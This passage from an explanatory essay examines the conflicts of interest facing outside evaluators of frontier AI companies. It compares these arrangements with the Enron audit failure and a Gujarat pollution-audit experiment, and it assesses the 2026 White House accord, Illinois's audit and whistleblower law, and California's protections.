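That dependence can influence a report even when no fee is paid. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They later edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that when drafting,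 editing and redacting the report, they had taken into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

METR and Redwood's worry was much like that of an auditor who fears losing a client, but their reason was public-spirited. If a harsh report ended their access, the next incident might go uninvestigated. This reasoning is sound, but it could justify a slightly softer tone every time. To their credit, they told readers about the worry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly disclosed that any participating company could have withdrawn partway through, and that METR marked redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

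Anthropic's other main arrangement is much closer to the auditor's position. It named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay directly for the work, which is led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess. The choice of Accenture is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models, which include financial independence.

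In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. Faculty may still do honest and useful work, but it could face a similar conflict of interest, because a critical report could cost its parent company far more than Faculty earns from an evaluation.

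### Does it matter who chooses the evaluator?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison leaves out the examiners' legal powers and the fact that a bank can't choose its examiners or replace them with friendlier ones if it dislikes their findings. American national banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees to the regulator, so payment alone may not be the main problem.

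The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. In a 2013 study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, other teams rechecked some of their readings, and the auditors later earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

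The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not say how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' choice of auditor. The chance of a catastrophe also can't be remeasured the way a second team can remeasure a chimney. But AI companies could copy most of the design. They could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators and have a second group repeat some of the tests.

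### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Neither of the two main policies of 2026 does this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single way of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards.

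Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and an evaluator might test controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors, but anyone can check her description against the one-page text.

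Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The lead auditor must sign the report and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

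These rules address shares and success fees, but the ordinary conflict of interest remains because the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. They also have the auditor check only whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework. The company writes that framework itself, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk, whereas a financial auditor applies standards that her client didn't write. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass easily while one with a stricter framework failed.

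TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The auditors probably will, but an AI company's own staff already reach equally subjective conclusions and have more reason to favour the company. The objection therefore supports clearer standards more than it supports having no auditor.

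The fines may not worry a large company. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a $3 million fine would be like a 20-cent fine for someone with $100,000. The law does not let private citizens sue. A public finding that a company had broken its own rules might hurt it more than a fine.

The law may also not last in its present form. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, which supported the Illinois bill, privately circulated a draft federal law that would have stopped states from requiring independent evaluations. After criticism, the company said it would rewrite that part and let states set standards for evaluators.

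| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can limit publication | Does the auditor's conflict return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors; companies provide access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Partly, because METR needs continued access |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, on terms still unsettled in October | Yes, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
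| OpenAI's outside assessors | OpenAI | Still an open question in October | OpenAI can redact confidential information | At least through access |
| White House accord | Each company | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing in it prevents this |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The developer can redact the public copy | Yes, though neither may own a stake in the other |

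### Protection for employees who speak up

An outside evaluator often needs an employee to tell her where to look. Illinois will protect some of these employees from January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, the rules forbid silencing or punishing employees who reveal what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers will also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has had similar protections since the start of 2026.

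Both laws cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to notice a danger may have to rely on more general laws. The requirement that the danger be specific and substantial may also discourage reports from someone who has an ambiguous test result and a bad feeling about it, though many safety problems probably begin that way.

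California's law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs after talking to evaluators, even if the researchers' account of the dismissals is right. A state could fill this gap by adding approved evaluators to the people an employee may safely tell. Without that protection, employees may be afraid to talk to evaluators even when the company lets them work in its office.
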